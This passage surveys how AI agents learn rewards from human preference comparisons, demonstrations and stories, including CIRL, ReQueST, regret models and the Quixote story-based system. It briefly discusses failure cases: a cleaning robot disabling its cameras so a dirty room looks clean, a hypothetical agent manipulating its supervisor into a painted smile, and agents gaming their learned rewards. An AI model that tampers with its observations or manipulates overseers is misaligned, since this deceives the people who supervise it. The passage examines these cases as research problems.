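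A comparison is an odd kind of action in a CIRL game because it has no consequences of its own. Pressing the button for either clip brings the human no immediate reward, so if she maximised only that, she would have no reason to choose one clip over the other. Her answer has value to her only because of what the predictor learns from it, and in this sense every comparison is pedagogic.

People can also use comparisons to teach in a stronger sense. Christiano and colleagues asked people comparing clips of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to prefer those in which it was standing upright. The agent learned significantly better from these answers than from automatic answers based on the task's true reward. A predictor that interpreted people's answers as a plain report of the true reward would have been slightly wrong, but more useful for training.

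Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar connection using a different game, in which neither player knows the reward parameter θ, but the human observes the rewards and can learn from them. Each comparison is a human action in the game, a choice between two trajectories.

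One of Chan's examples shows why the human's experience matters. A person likes either tea or coffee. The drink she likes gives her a reward of 1, and the other gives her nothing. Making a drink herself reduces her reward by 0.1. If she knows her taste, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and make the same drink from then on. If she doesn't, her first choice is a guess, and a robot that copies it forever gives her an average reward of only 0.5 a day. Without help, she would get 0.9 a day once she had learned what she likes. The robot does best by making her a drink on the first day so that she can find out whether she likes it, letting her make her own on the second, and making that same drink from then on.

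The same holds if the robot asks her to compare clips of tea and coffee. The robot would learn nothing from her answer on the first morning, but once she has tasted one of them, it could learn from her answer which she prefers. Asking someone about past events therefore has an advantage over watching what she chooses for the future, provided that she has experienced the rewards of those events.

### Does a comparison teach only about the past?

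Taken literally, Everitt and Hutter's claim about comparisons is wrong, because judgements about past events also change the predictor's estimates for other events, through θ or through a neural network's weights. Christiano and colleagues' method depended on this, because people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The predictor had to score the rest without a human judgement, including behaviour that no earlier version of the agent had produced.

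The same paper shows that such generalisation has limits. A predictor that learned only from comparisons made at the beginning of training, when the agent was still unskilled, captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues conclude that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

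A weaker version of the claim therefore holds. Comparisons of past events are informative about the future to the extent that the future resembles the clips. Where it doesn't, people can correct the predictor's mistakes only after the agent has acted on them. This delay is harmless if the result is an endless rally, but more worrying if the agent's first attempt at something new is to disable its cameras.

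Everitt and Hutter answer that the predictor can "demand confirmation" before it gives a good-looking situation high reward. They don't give a rule for this. A simple rule would be to give any unconfirmed situation the lowest reward that is still plausible given the predictor's evidence.

In the example of the cleaning robot with cameras, the resident might have valued either a clean floor or a clean camera picture, and averaging over the two gave switching off the cameras a higher score than cleaning. A predictor that uses the lowest plausible value would give switching off the cameras a score of 0, so the robot would clean.

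A comparison could then settle the question. Suppose the cameras failed last week, and a separate, trusted camera recorded the dirty room. The resident compares this recording with one of a clean room with working cameras and prefers the clean room. The robot learns as much from her answer as it did from hearing her wipe under the sofa, so it now cleans even with the averaging predictor.

This supports the second half of Everitt and Hutter's claim, with two reservations. A cautious predictor also withholds reward from harmless novelties, such as a better way of cleaning. And the caution comes from the scoring rule, so it would work just as well for a predictor that learned from human actions. Christiano and colleagues' system lacked this caution. They trained several predictors and used their disagreements to choose which clips to ask people about, but the agent maximised the average of the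 predicted rewards.

If the agent is not cautious, protection comes from later feedback. Everitt and Hutter note that if an agent finds a way to make a bad situation look good, people can report that the situation is bad, and the agent must then do something useful or find another trick. How well this works depends on how quickly the predictor learns and how easily the agent finds new tricks.

### Clips of things that never happened

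Nothing in the Bradley–Terry formula requires the clips to be recordings. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, asked about trajectories that a computer had made up. Their method, called ReQueST, first collects random behaviour from the environment and uses it to train a model of how situations begin and what each action leads to. It then searches for imagined trajectories of four kinds:

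- trajectories on which several reward predictors disagree
- trajectories with high predicted reward, some of which may turn out to be bad
- trajectories with low predicted reward, which give examples of danger
- trajectories unlike any that the user has already judged

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the predictors train on the labels. An agent acts on the learned reward only after the labeling and training are finished. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could serve the same purpose as these labels.

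The trolley problem illustrates the benefit of choosing which cases to ask about. A train driver can let the train continue towards several people or divert it towards one. In common situations, one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, so someone who wants the fewest deaths and someone who objects to actively causing one will make the same choice. Clips of these situations can't show which view a person holds. ReQueST would look for the rare case in which the two views lead to different choices and ask the person about it.

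In a navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent never entered one. Methods adapted from earlier work learned to recognise none, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. The users were simulated, so the experiment doesn't test how well people judge imagined events. Reddy and colleagues limit how unrealistic the trajectories can be, because users may not understand them otherwise. If the limit is too strict, the search can't reach the unusual cases that make it worthwhile.

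Hypothetical clips are not limited to past events. They can even show trajectories that are unavailable to the human at the time, whereas her actions only show how she compares the available ones. But the clips' accuracy depends on the model that generates them. To get a useful answer about switching off the cameras, the system would have to predict that the floor stays dirty and show this to the resident. If it showed her what the robot's own cameras would record, she wouldn't see the dirt either.

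### Do people compare rewards or prospects?

So far, we have assumed that a person judges a clip by the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, doubt that people do this. They describe two clips of a fast car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends. In the other, the car escapes a likely crash and only scrapes the wall. The car in the first clip hasn't lost any reward yet, so the usual formula predicts that people will prefer that clip, but most people would probably prefer the second.

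Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, then

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end))

V is the value of a state for someone who acts perfectly from then on. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −5. The first car starts in a safe position, worth 0, receives no reward during the clip, and ends in a position worth −100, so the clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car starts in a position worth −5, because a scrape is the best outcome still possible. It receives −5 during the clip and ends in safety, worth 0, so the regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The choice formula uses the negative of regret in place of reward.

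If people judge clips in this way, a comparison of past events carries information about the future, because V(end) is the value of what could happen after the clip stops. In the corridor, suppose each clip shows only the first step after the junction, before anyone reaches a room, so neither contains any reward. Under the usual formula, the woman is equally likely to prefer either clip, and the robot learns nothing from her answer. Under the regret formula, the left turn has a regret of 0 if K is true and 2 if W is true, and the right turn has the opposite. If she prefers the left clip, the robot's belief in K rises to 0.88.

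To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van drives across a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each move had smaller costs. After removing participants who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The prediction error, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.62 for the reward formula and 0.57 for the regret formula, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the two formulas gave people's actual answers a typical probability of roughly 54 and 57 per cent respectively, so neither predicted individual answers well.

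Among pairs of clips with the same difference in collected reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position had improved more, which further supports the role of prospects. The regret formula also needed less data. When the researchers divided the comparisons into sets of about 18 to 90, it led to near-optimal driving more often than the other formula. Both did well with larger sets.

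The regret formula assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, which requires knowing what is likely to follow. A chess novice, for example, may not notice that a position is lost. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they use. Their participants had also learned the rewards before comparing clips, which all came from the same map.

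#### What reward comparisons leave out

Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, comparisons based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on collected reward may not. Suppose each step on the way to a goal has a reward of −1, and a predictor overestimates every step's reward by 2. The totals for clips of equal length all rise by the same amount, so the probability of each preference between them doesn't change. But each step now has a reward of 1, so an agent trained on these rewards will avoid the goal to keep walking. A human's choice between a short route and a long one could reveal this mistake.

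Gambles cause a different problem. Suppose someone can take nothing or accept an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. If she always prefers the clip with more reward, she ranks winning first, taking nothing second and losing last, whatever the size of the prize, so we can't tell from her answers whether the gamble is worth taking. If she compares by regret, she prefers clips of people accepting the gamble, including those who lose, exactly when the prize is above 10. Noise in her answers would help with the reward formula, as it did at the junction.

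#### Reading prospects as rewards

Christiano and colleagues' predictors used the reward formula, but there are signs that they also learned something about prospects. With 1,400 automatic comparisons, agents on the robotics tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the predictor gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before high reward, which makes learning easier.

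*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people compare by regret but the predictor is trained as if they compared by reward. The predictor then learns the *advantage* of each action, which is the action's value minus the value of the best action available. At the junction, if K is true, it learns 0 for turning left and −2 for turning right. An agent that picks the action with the highest number will choose correctly there.

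Mistaking advantages for rewards matters when the predictor scores whole trajectories from different starting points. Suppose the woman is at the door of either the kitchen or the workshop and only has to walk in. Walking in is the best she can do from either door, so its advantage is 0 in both cases. A predictor that reads these advantages as rewards will rate the two trajectories equally, although the one that ends in the kitchen is worth 2 and the one that ends in the workshop is worth 0. Each advantage already includes the effect of looking ahead, which the predictor can't separate from the reward.

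### Many kinds of feedback as choices

Turns at a junction and answers about clips both fit a general scheme by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice c from a set of options C. A *grounding function* ψ then turns each option into a trajectory, or into several possible ones:

P(c | θ) = exp(β × U(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β × U(ψ(c′); θ))

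U is the utility of the trajectory, and the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The button has no value of its own, so grounding links the choice to a trajectory that has one. For a comparison, the choice "clip 1" stands for the trajectory in clip 1, and C contains just the two clips. For a demonstration, C contains every trajectory the human could have shown. Jeon and colleagues also give a version that uses the values of actions, as the junction model does.

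The size of C affects how much the robot can learn. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, while a perfect choice among 64 routes can carry six. Jeon and colleagues give an example with a rug on the way to a goal. If someone compares two routes that both reach the goal, the robot can learn that she wants to keep off the rug, but not that she wants to reach the goal. The robot can learn both from a demonstration, because the options then include routes that miss the goal. However, the robot must then assume which options she considered, and it may be wrong.

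The scheme also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice between trajectories. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen between the robot stopping where it is and the robot continuing as planned. Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to have a reward 2 higher or 2 lower than stopping. With β = 1, being switched off raises its belief that the plan is worse to 0.88, even though the planned trajectory never took place. The inference assumes that the human knew what the robot was about to do.

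The distinction between actions and preferences is therefore less sharp than Everitt and Hutter's comparison implies. Whether feedback informs the reward predictor about future trajectories depends on which trajectories its options represent. Recorded clips show past trajectories, but imagined clips and an off switch can involve trajectories that have not happened yet.

### Combining demonstrations and comparisons

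If pieces of feedback are independent given θ, a robot can multiply their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of feedback. Suppose the woman's turns are noisy, with β = 0.25, and her answers about clips are more reliable, with β = 1. One left turn multiplies the odds of K by about 1.65, and one answer favouring the kitchen clip multiplies them by about 7.4. Together they raise the belief in K from 0.5 to 0.92. The robot would be overconfident if the turn and the answer both depended on the same mistake, such as her believing that the kitchen is open when it is closed.

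The robot can also choose what kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues let it pick the kind it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, to refine its estimate. This fits the difference in the options they give the human, since a demonstration can rule out many reward functions at once, while a comparison can concentrate on the few that remain. The designers of two earlier systems, including one that Ibarz and others built for Atari games in 2018, had already chosen this order by hand.

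When people can choose how to give feedback, their choice is also informative. For example, switching off the robot instead of correcting it or telling it what to do suggests that the person thought stopping it was more appropriate.

Comparisons can also make poor demonstrations useful. Schwarzer and colleagues describe how Brown and others in 2020 learned from preferences over flawed demonstrations. If two attempts both miss the goal but one comes closer, a robot that treats both as nearly optimal will learn the wrong goal, but it can learn from a ranking which direction is better. Later methods produced the rankings automatically by adding noise to behaviour and assuming that noisier versions were worse. Schwarzer and colleagues also describe a growing body of robotics research, with examples from 2024 to 2026, that derives progress or preference labels from the demonstrations themselves.

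### Comparisons of text

Knox and colleagues considered the training of large language models arguably the most important use of preference learning by 2022. In the best-known systems, each "clip" is a single step, such as one reply to a user's message. There are then no later rewards to discount, so the reward formula can't reveal the discount factor.

The difference between reward and regret also depends on where the clip ends. Knox and colleagues show that the two formulas are equivalent if both clips start in the same state, end the task and have outcomes that are not left to chance. Two answers to the same question meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. In a longer conversation, a person may prefer a reply because of where it leads, for example when it asks about something the assistant needs to know. A model trained on that preference as if it were a report of immediate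 reward would learn to value such questions for themselves, even when the assistant already knows the answer.

Chatbot training still usually included reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2025, when Laidlaw and colleagues outlined an alternative based on assistance games. In that design, a clarifying question has value only if it leads to a better result by the end of the conversation.

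## Comparison with learning from stories

When a robot sees a woman turn left, it has to guess what she wanted and what she knew. A written account can include both, along with how things turned out. This is one reason Everitt and Hutter think stories have a wider reach than human actions or preference comparisons. Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed learning from stories in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016). Riedl explained in Vice's *AI can learn values from reading* that human culture has no user manual but has plenty of stories about good and bad behaviour.

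### The junction as a story

Suppose a colleague writes, "Maria was hungry, so she turned left for the kitchen. She didn't know it had closed. She found the door locked and went back to work without lunch." In the earlier closed-kitchen example, a robot that saw only the left turn became more confident that the woman wanted the printer. A predictor that interprets Maria's story correctly can't make this mistake, because the text gives both her goal and her false belief.

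Stories can also cover events that nobody should demonstrate. If another account describes someone who walked into the kitchen during a fire and ended up in hospital, the predictor can give that trajectory a low reward before any person or robot tries it. To learn the same thing from actions, the robot would have to watch someone see the smoke and turn away.

A predictor can compare several accounts of the same kind of event. Suppose it is estimating whether the workshop is a safe way out during a kitchen fire, and each author has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. If it starts at 50 per cent, one account in favour of the workshop raises the probability to 80 per cent, and three raise it to 98 per cent. If the second and third authors copied the first, the probability should stay at 80 per cent.

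### How Quixote turns accounts into rewards

The system that Riedl and Harrison built, called Quixote, needs much less understanding of language than these examples do. It learns one task at a time from many short accounts of that task. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, describe the following steps:

1. Crowd workers write down how they think the task usually goes, in simple sentences with one verb each.
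2. The software groups sentences with similar meanings into events and discards sentences that fit no group. It then learns the orders in which the events can happen. The result is a *plot graph*, and each route through it is a *plot*, one way of doing the task.
3. The software compares the wording of each event with the labels of the agent's possible actions. If the similarity is above a threshold, it treats them as a match. It removes events that match no action.
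4. It arranges the remaining plots in a tree that branches wherever they diverge, and the agent keeps track of its place in the tree. Otherwise, the agent could collect the same reward forever by walking in and out of a building.
5. The agent receives a reward for each action that takes it to the next event in a plot, and every other action costs it 1.

The first two steps come from Scheherazade, an earlier Georgia Tech system for creating interactive fiction. According to DARPA (2013), Scheherazade can handle any topic where people generally agree on the main events, even if they disagree about their order.

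The people who write the stories don't know what the agent's world looks like, and they leave out steps that seem obvious. The agent fills these gaps using ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds the quickest way from one event to the next.

In Quixote, Harrison and Riedl treat the stories as examples of believable behaviour and look for rewards that keep the agent's behaviour believable, rather than inferring a reward parameter θ. If every story about a lunch break includes a left turn at the junction, Quixote will reward turning left. But it won't infer whether people turn left for the food or the company, so unlike a CIRL robot, it can't estimate the value of a pantry on another floor.

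### A robbery and a trip to the pharmacy

Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote in Robbery World, a simulation with a robber called John, a bank teller called Sally, and the police. The simulation has 97 possible actions, and a single policy controls all the characters. When the only reward was for reaching the end of the scenario, the police came at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, emptied the cash register and left without dealing with anyone.

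For the story-based rewards, they used 60 crowdsourced accounts of a bank robbery, from which the software derived about 350,000 plots, most of them small variations in order. When the researchers matched events to actions by hand, the characters acted out one of these plots. The results with automatic matching depended on the similarity threshold:

| Threshold | Plots left after matching | What the characters did |
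|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | Followed a plot without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | Behaved much as they did with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | Followed a plot, but with odd actions |

At the lowest threshold, the software matched events to actions that had little to do with them. No action corresponds to "John sees Sally", for example, but the software had to match it to an action above the threshold. John earned the reward for many different events by showing Sally his gun. The behaviour still counted as consistent with the stories, because the measure checked only the sequence of events that the software recorded.

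Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, in a companion paper also called *Learning from Stories*, used a more ordinary task in which an agent has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy and take it home. It can buy weak drugs with money from the bank, or strong drugs if it also has a prescription from a clinic or a doctor. Each medical examination fails a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs, which takes fewer steps.

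The trained Quixote agent went to the clinic, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor after going to the bank, and if that failed too, it bought the weak drugs. The researchers showed replays to 83 people and asked which of two agents seemed more humanlike. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing drugs home, viewers chose the Quixote agent 74 times and the other 20 times. In 91 comparisons with an agent modelled on human players, they chose the Quixote agent 14 times and the human-based agent 42 times. They rated the rest as equal. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while the Quixote agent stopped at the bank between attempts because it was on the way.

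This was an easy test of learning from stories, because the researchers wrote all 213 stories themselves and matched the events to actions by hand. They then removed single events from the plots to simulate matching failures. The agent still behaved acceptably in most cases, but it stole when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either drug.

Ambiguous matches caused the same problem. The software matched the event "buy strong drugs" to both purchasing them and picking them up. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 for purchasing and 0.85 for picking up, the basic reward is 10, and there is a penalty of 1 for asking for the drugs before purchasing them. Purchasing then gives 9 − 1 = 8 and picking up gives 8.5, so the agent steals. With a basic reward of 30, purchasing gives 26 and picking up gives 25.5, so the agent purchases the drugs.

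The agent's honesty was fragile because theft carried the same penalty of 1 as a wrong turn or any other action that doesn't advance the plot. Quixote can therefore steer an agent towards the behaviour in its stories, but it can't be used to warn the agent about a disaster, which was the main attraction of stories in the kitchen fire example. To learn about disasters, a predictor also needs examples of what not to do.

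### Norms from a children's comic

In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues found such examples in *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves badly, so the character's name shows whether an action is *normative*, meaning that it conforms to what society expects. The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the names with pronouns, and trained language models on half of them to recognise normative behaviour.

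They tested the classifiers on the other half and on two unrelated collections of story events. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plots for fiction writers, and the other from summaries of science fiction films and series. Crowd workers labelled these events, and the researchers kept only those the workers largely agreed on. The table shows the best classifier's accuracy on each test set. The last column, calculated from the reported precision and recall, shows the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

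| Test sentences | Trained on the comic only | Also trained on similar events | Always the more common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 90.8% | – | about 51% |
| *Plotto* | 74.1% | 83.8% | about 74% |
| Science fiction | 73.1% | 87.4% | about 63% |

Frazier and colleagues conclude that the comic provides a strong prior for judging behaviour elsewhere. The *Plotto* result is weaker than it looks, since a program that ignored the text would have been right about as often. The classifier did pick up some information from the text, because its answers correlated with the crowd workers' labels (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it needed labelled examples from the new setting to become reliable.

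The classifier did better on the comic itself than 20 human participants, who agreed with the strip's labels 82 per cent of the time. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from how the comic is written. The classifier also labels each sentence separately, although whether an action is acceptable often depends on what happened before it.

### Training an agent with the norms

A classifier can score a description of an action, but an agent has to weigh that score against its task. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) tested ways to do this in three small text-based worlds. In one, a child gets ready for a team game and can help or annoy the other players. In another, a superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. In the last, a post office clerk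 earns rewards for stamping forms, and each time the clerk helps someone, one of the forms may lose its reward.

For each action, the classifier gives one score for how normative it seems and another for how non-normative it seems. Al Nahian and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- multiply the task reward by the normative score
- multiply the task reward by the difference between the two scores
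- leave the task reward alone, and multiply the agent's own score for each action by that difference before it chooses

The last method is a form of *policy shaping*. An agent trained on the task reward alone served as a baseline.

All the agents earned the maximum task reward in the first two worlds. The baseline superhero preferred the violent route. The two agents with adjusted rewards almost always took the peaceful route. The agent with policy shaping also favoured the peaceful route, but not consistently.

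In the post office, only the agent with policy shaping regularly helped people. It earned about 40 per cent of the highest task reward seen. The other two methods gave the agent no incentive to help, because helping earns no task reward and multiplying zero by any score gives zero. Policy shaping avoids this problem because it changes how likely the agent is to choose each action, whatever reward follows.

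The results also depended on how people described the actions. Fifty crowd workers wrote the descriptions, three for each action. The superhero strongly preferred normative actions with two sets of descriptions, but with the third, the classifier misclassified several actions and the superhero took a mix of peaceful and violent ones.

Some of the classifier's average ratings were strange. It rated annoying teammates, making fun of them, and shooting the robbers as more likely to be normative than not, and walking south as more likely to be non-normative. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a norm classifier can influence an agent than that this classifier had learned the right norms.

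*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also uses stories to train agents when how they reach a goal matters as well as whether they reach it. The paper reports that the method visibly changed the agents' behaviour without making them worse at finishing their tasks.

### From a description to a state

As Everitt and Hutter claim, stories can describe the utility of past, present and future situations, but a reward predictor benefits only if it can identify those situations. The theorem on cross-checking assumes that the predictor can do this, because it allows for errors in the reported reward but not in the state to which the report refers.

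The experiments suggest that mistakes about what a story refers to are common. John's gun and the stolen medicine both resulted from matching a sentence to the wrong action, or to none. The stories were fine in both cases. More of them wouldn't have helped if the software had made the same matching error with every one, because comparing stories can reveal one author's mistake but not an error that affects them all.

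Everitt and Hutter give a hypothetical example in which an agent learns its reward function from books. Its predictor correctly infers that happiness is good but can't tell a real smile from a fake one, so the agent persuades its supervisor that a smile painted on their face would make them look more attractive. The predictor has learned a true statement about what people value but applies it to the wrong states.

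Human actions are easier than stories to connect to the robot's surroundings, though the robot can still misread them. The woman turns left in the same corridor that the robot has to plan in, so the robot doesn't need to connect the word "kitchen" with a room. A story about Maria's lunch could be about any kitchen, and the predictor has to infer whether it applies to this one.

Modern language models interpret text far better than the word-matching method in Quixote, which summed word vectors and ignored word order. Such a model would be unlikely to confuse seeing someone with showing them a gun. It would still have to connect the text with camera images and motor commands, and the painted smile is an example of getting that connection wrong.

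### Wrongdoing and omissions

Authors often describe behaviour they don't approve of. Robbery World unintentionally illustrates this, because Quixote used its stories to train an agent to rob a bank. In one of the crowdsourced accounts, the police catch John and a court convicts him, which a human reader would take as a sign that robbery is wrong. Quixote rewards an arrest as another plot event, just as it rewards taking the money.

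Riedl answers in Science Friday's *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong* (2016) that storytellers can't help giving their protagonists the values they would like to see in good citizens. Frazier and colleagues add that antagonists regularly break social norms, so stories contain examples of both following and breaking them. This reply works for Goofus and Gallant, whose names reliably label good and bad behaviour, but it works less well when the main character is a robber or the author's own values are bad. Frazier and colleagues reduced *Plotto* from 1,462 plot events to 900 because the book contained openly racist and misogynistic ones, which they had to recognise themselves using norms they hadn't learned from the book.

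People also leave out of their stories whatever they take for granted. Quixote partly addresses this by merging accounts, so if one person forgets to mention paying, others will probably include it. But merging can't restore a detail that everyone omits. An account of a lunch break won't mention that Maria walked around a vase in the corridor, since nothing happened to it. Quixote would send the agent from the junction to the kitchen by the quickest route, even if that went through the vase.

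Actions have an advantage over stories here because people show ordinary care constantly, as Alice did by leaving her vase intact, but seldom write about it. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) similarly objects to Riedl and Harrison's method on the grounds that stories may not be detailed enough to teach a complicated skill such as driving a car. A novel that includes a drive to the coast, for example, is unlikely to record how far the driver stayed from each cyclist.

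Stories misrepresent how often events happen because writers choose events that are interesting. If nine in ten thousand trips to the kitchen involve a fire, but half of all stories about kitchens do, a predictor that treats the stories as a sample of ordinary life will greatly overestimate the probability of a fire. The reward it predicts for a kitchen fire may still be accurate, but its estimate of the expected value of going to the kitchen will not be. The robot has to learn how often events happen from some other source.

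### Other people's norms and this person's wishes

Riedl hopes eventually to give computers all the stories of a culture and have them work out its values. Even if this succeeds, the result would describe the culture and not any particular person in it. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier reflects Western, and specifically American, norms. They used only recent strips because what the comic presented as good behaviour had changed since 1940. They say researchers could retrain the same models on stories from another society. Al Nahian and colleagues agree that any norm classifier could replace theirs, but note that suitably labelled collections of text are rare.

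Retraining a robot can replace one society's norms with another's, but it can't teach the robot whether the woman at the junction wants lunch, which the robot can infer from her own actions.

The robot can combine the two sources by treating stories as a prior, as Frazier and colleagues recommend. They expect learned norms to help most where demonstrations are hard to obtain, or where a robot might do harm before it has seen enough of them. Suppose the robot infers from the stories that 80 per cent of people who reach the junction at noon want the kitchen and the rest want the workshop. It begins with a belief of 0.8 in K and prepares for lunch. With β = 1, its belief in K falls to 0.35 if the woman then turns right, and to 0.07 if she turns right again the next day.

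Two turns are enough to outweigh the stories because the robot treats the stories as evidence about a typical person, whose wishes may differ from hers. The agents in the three text-based worlds couldn't adjust in this way because their classifier stayed fixed while they learned. An agent that had read about lunch breaks would keep favouring the kitchen however often she walked to the workshop.
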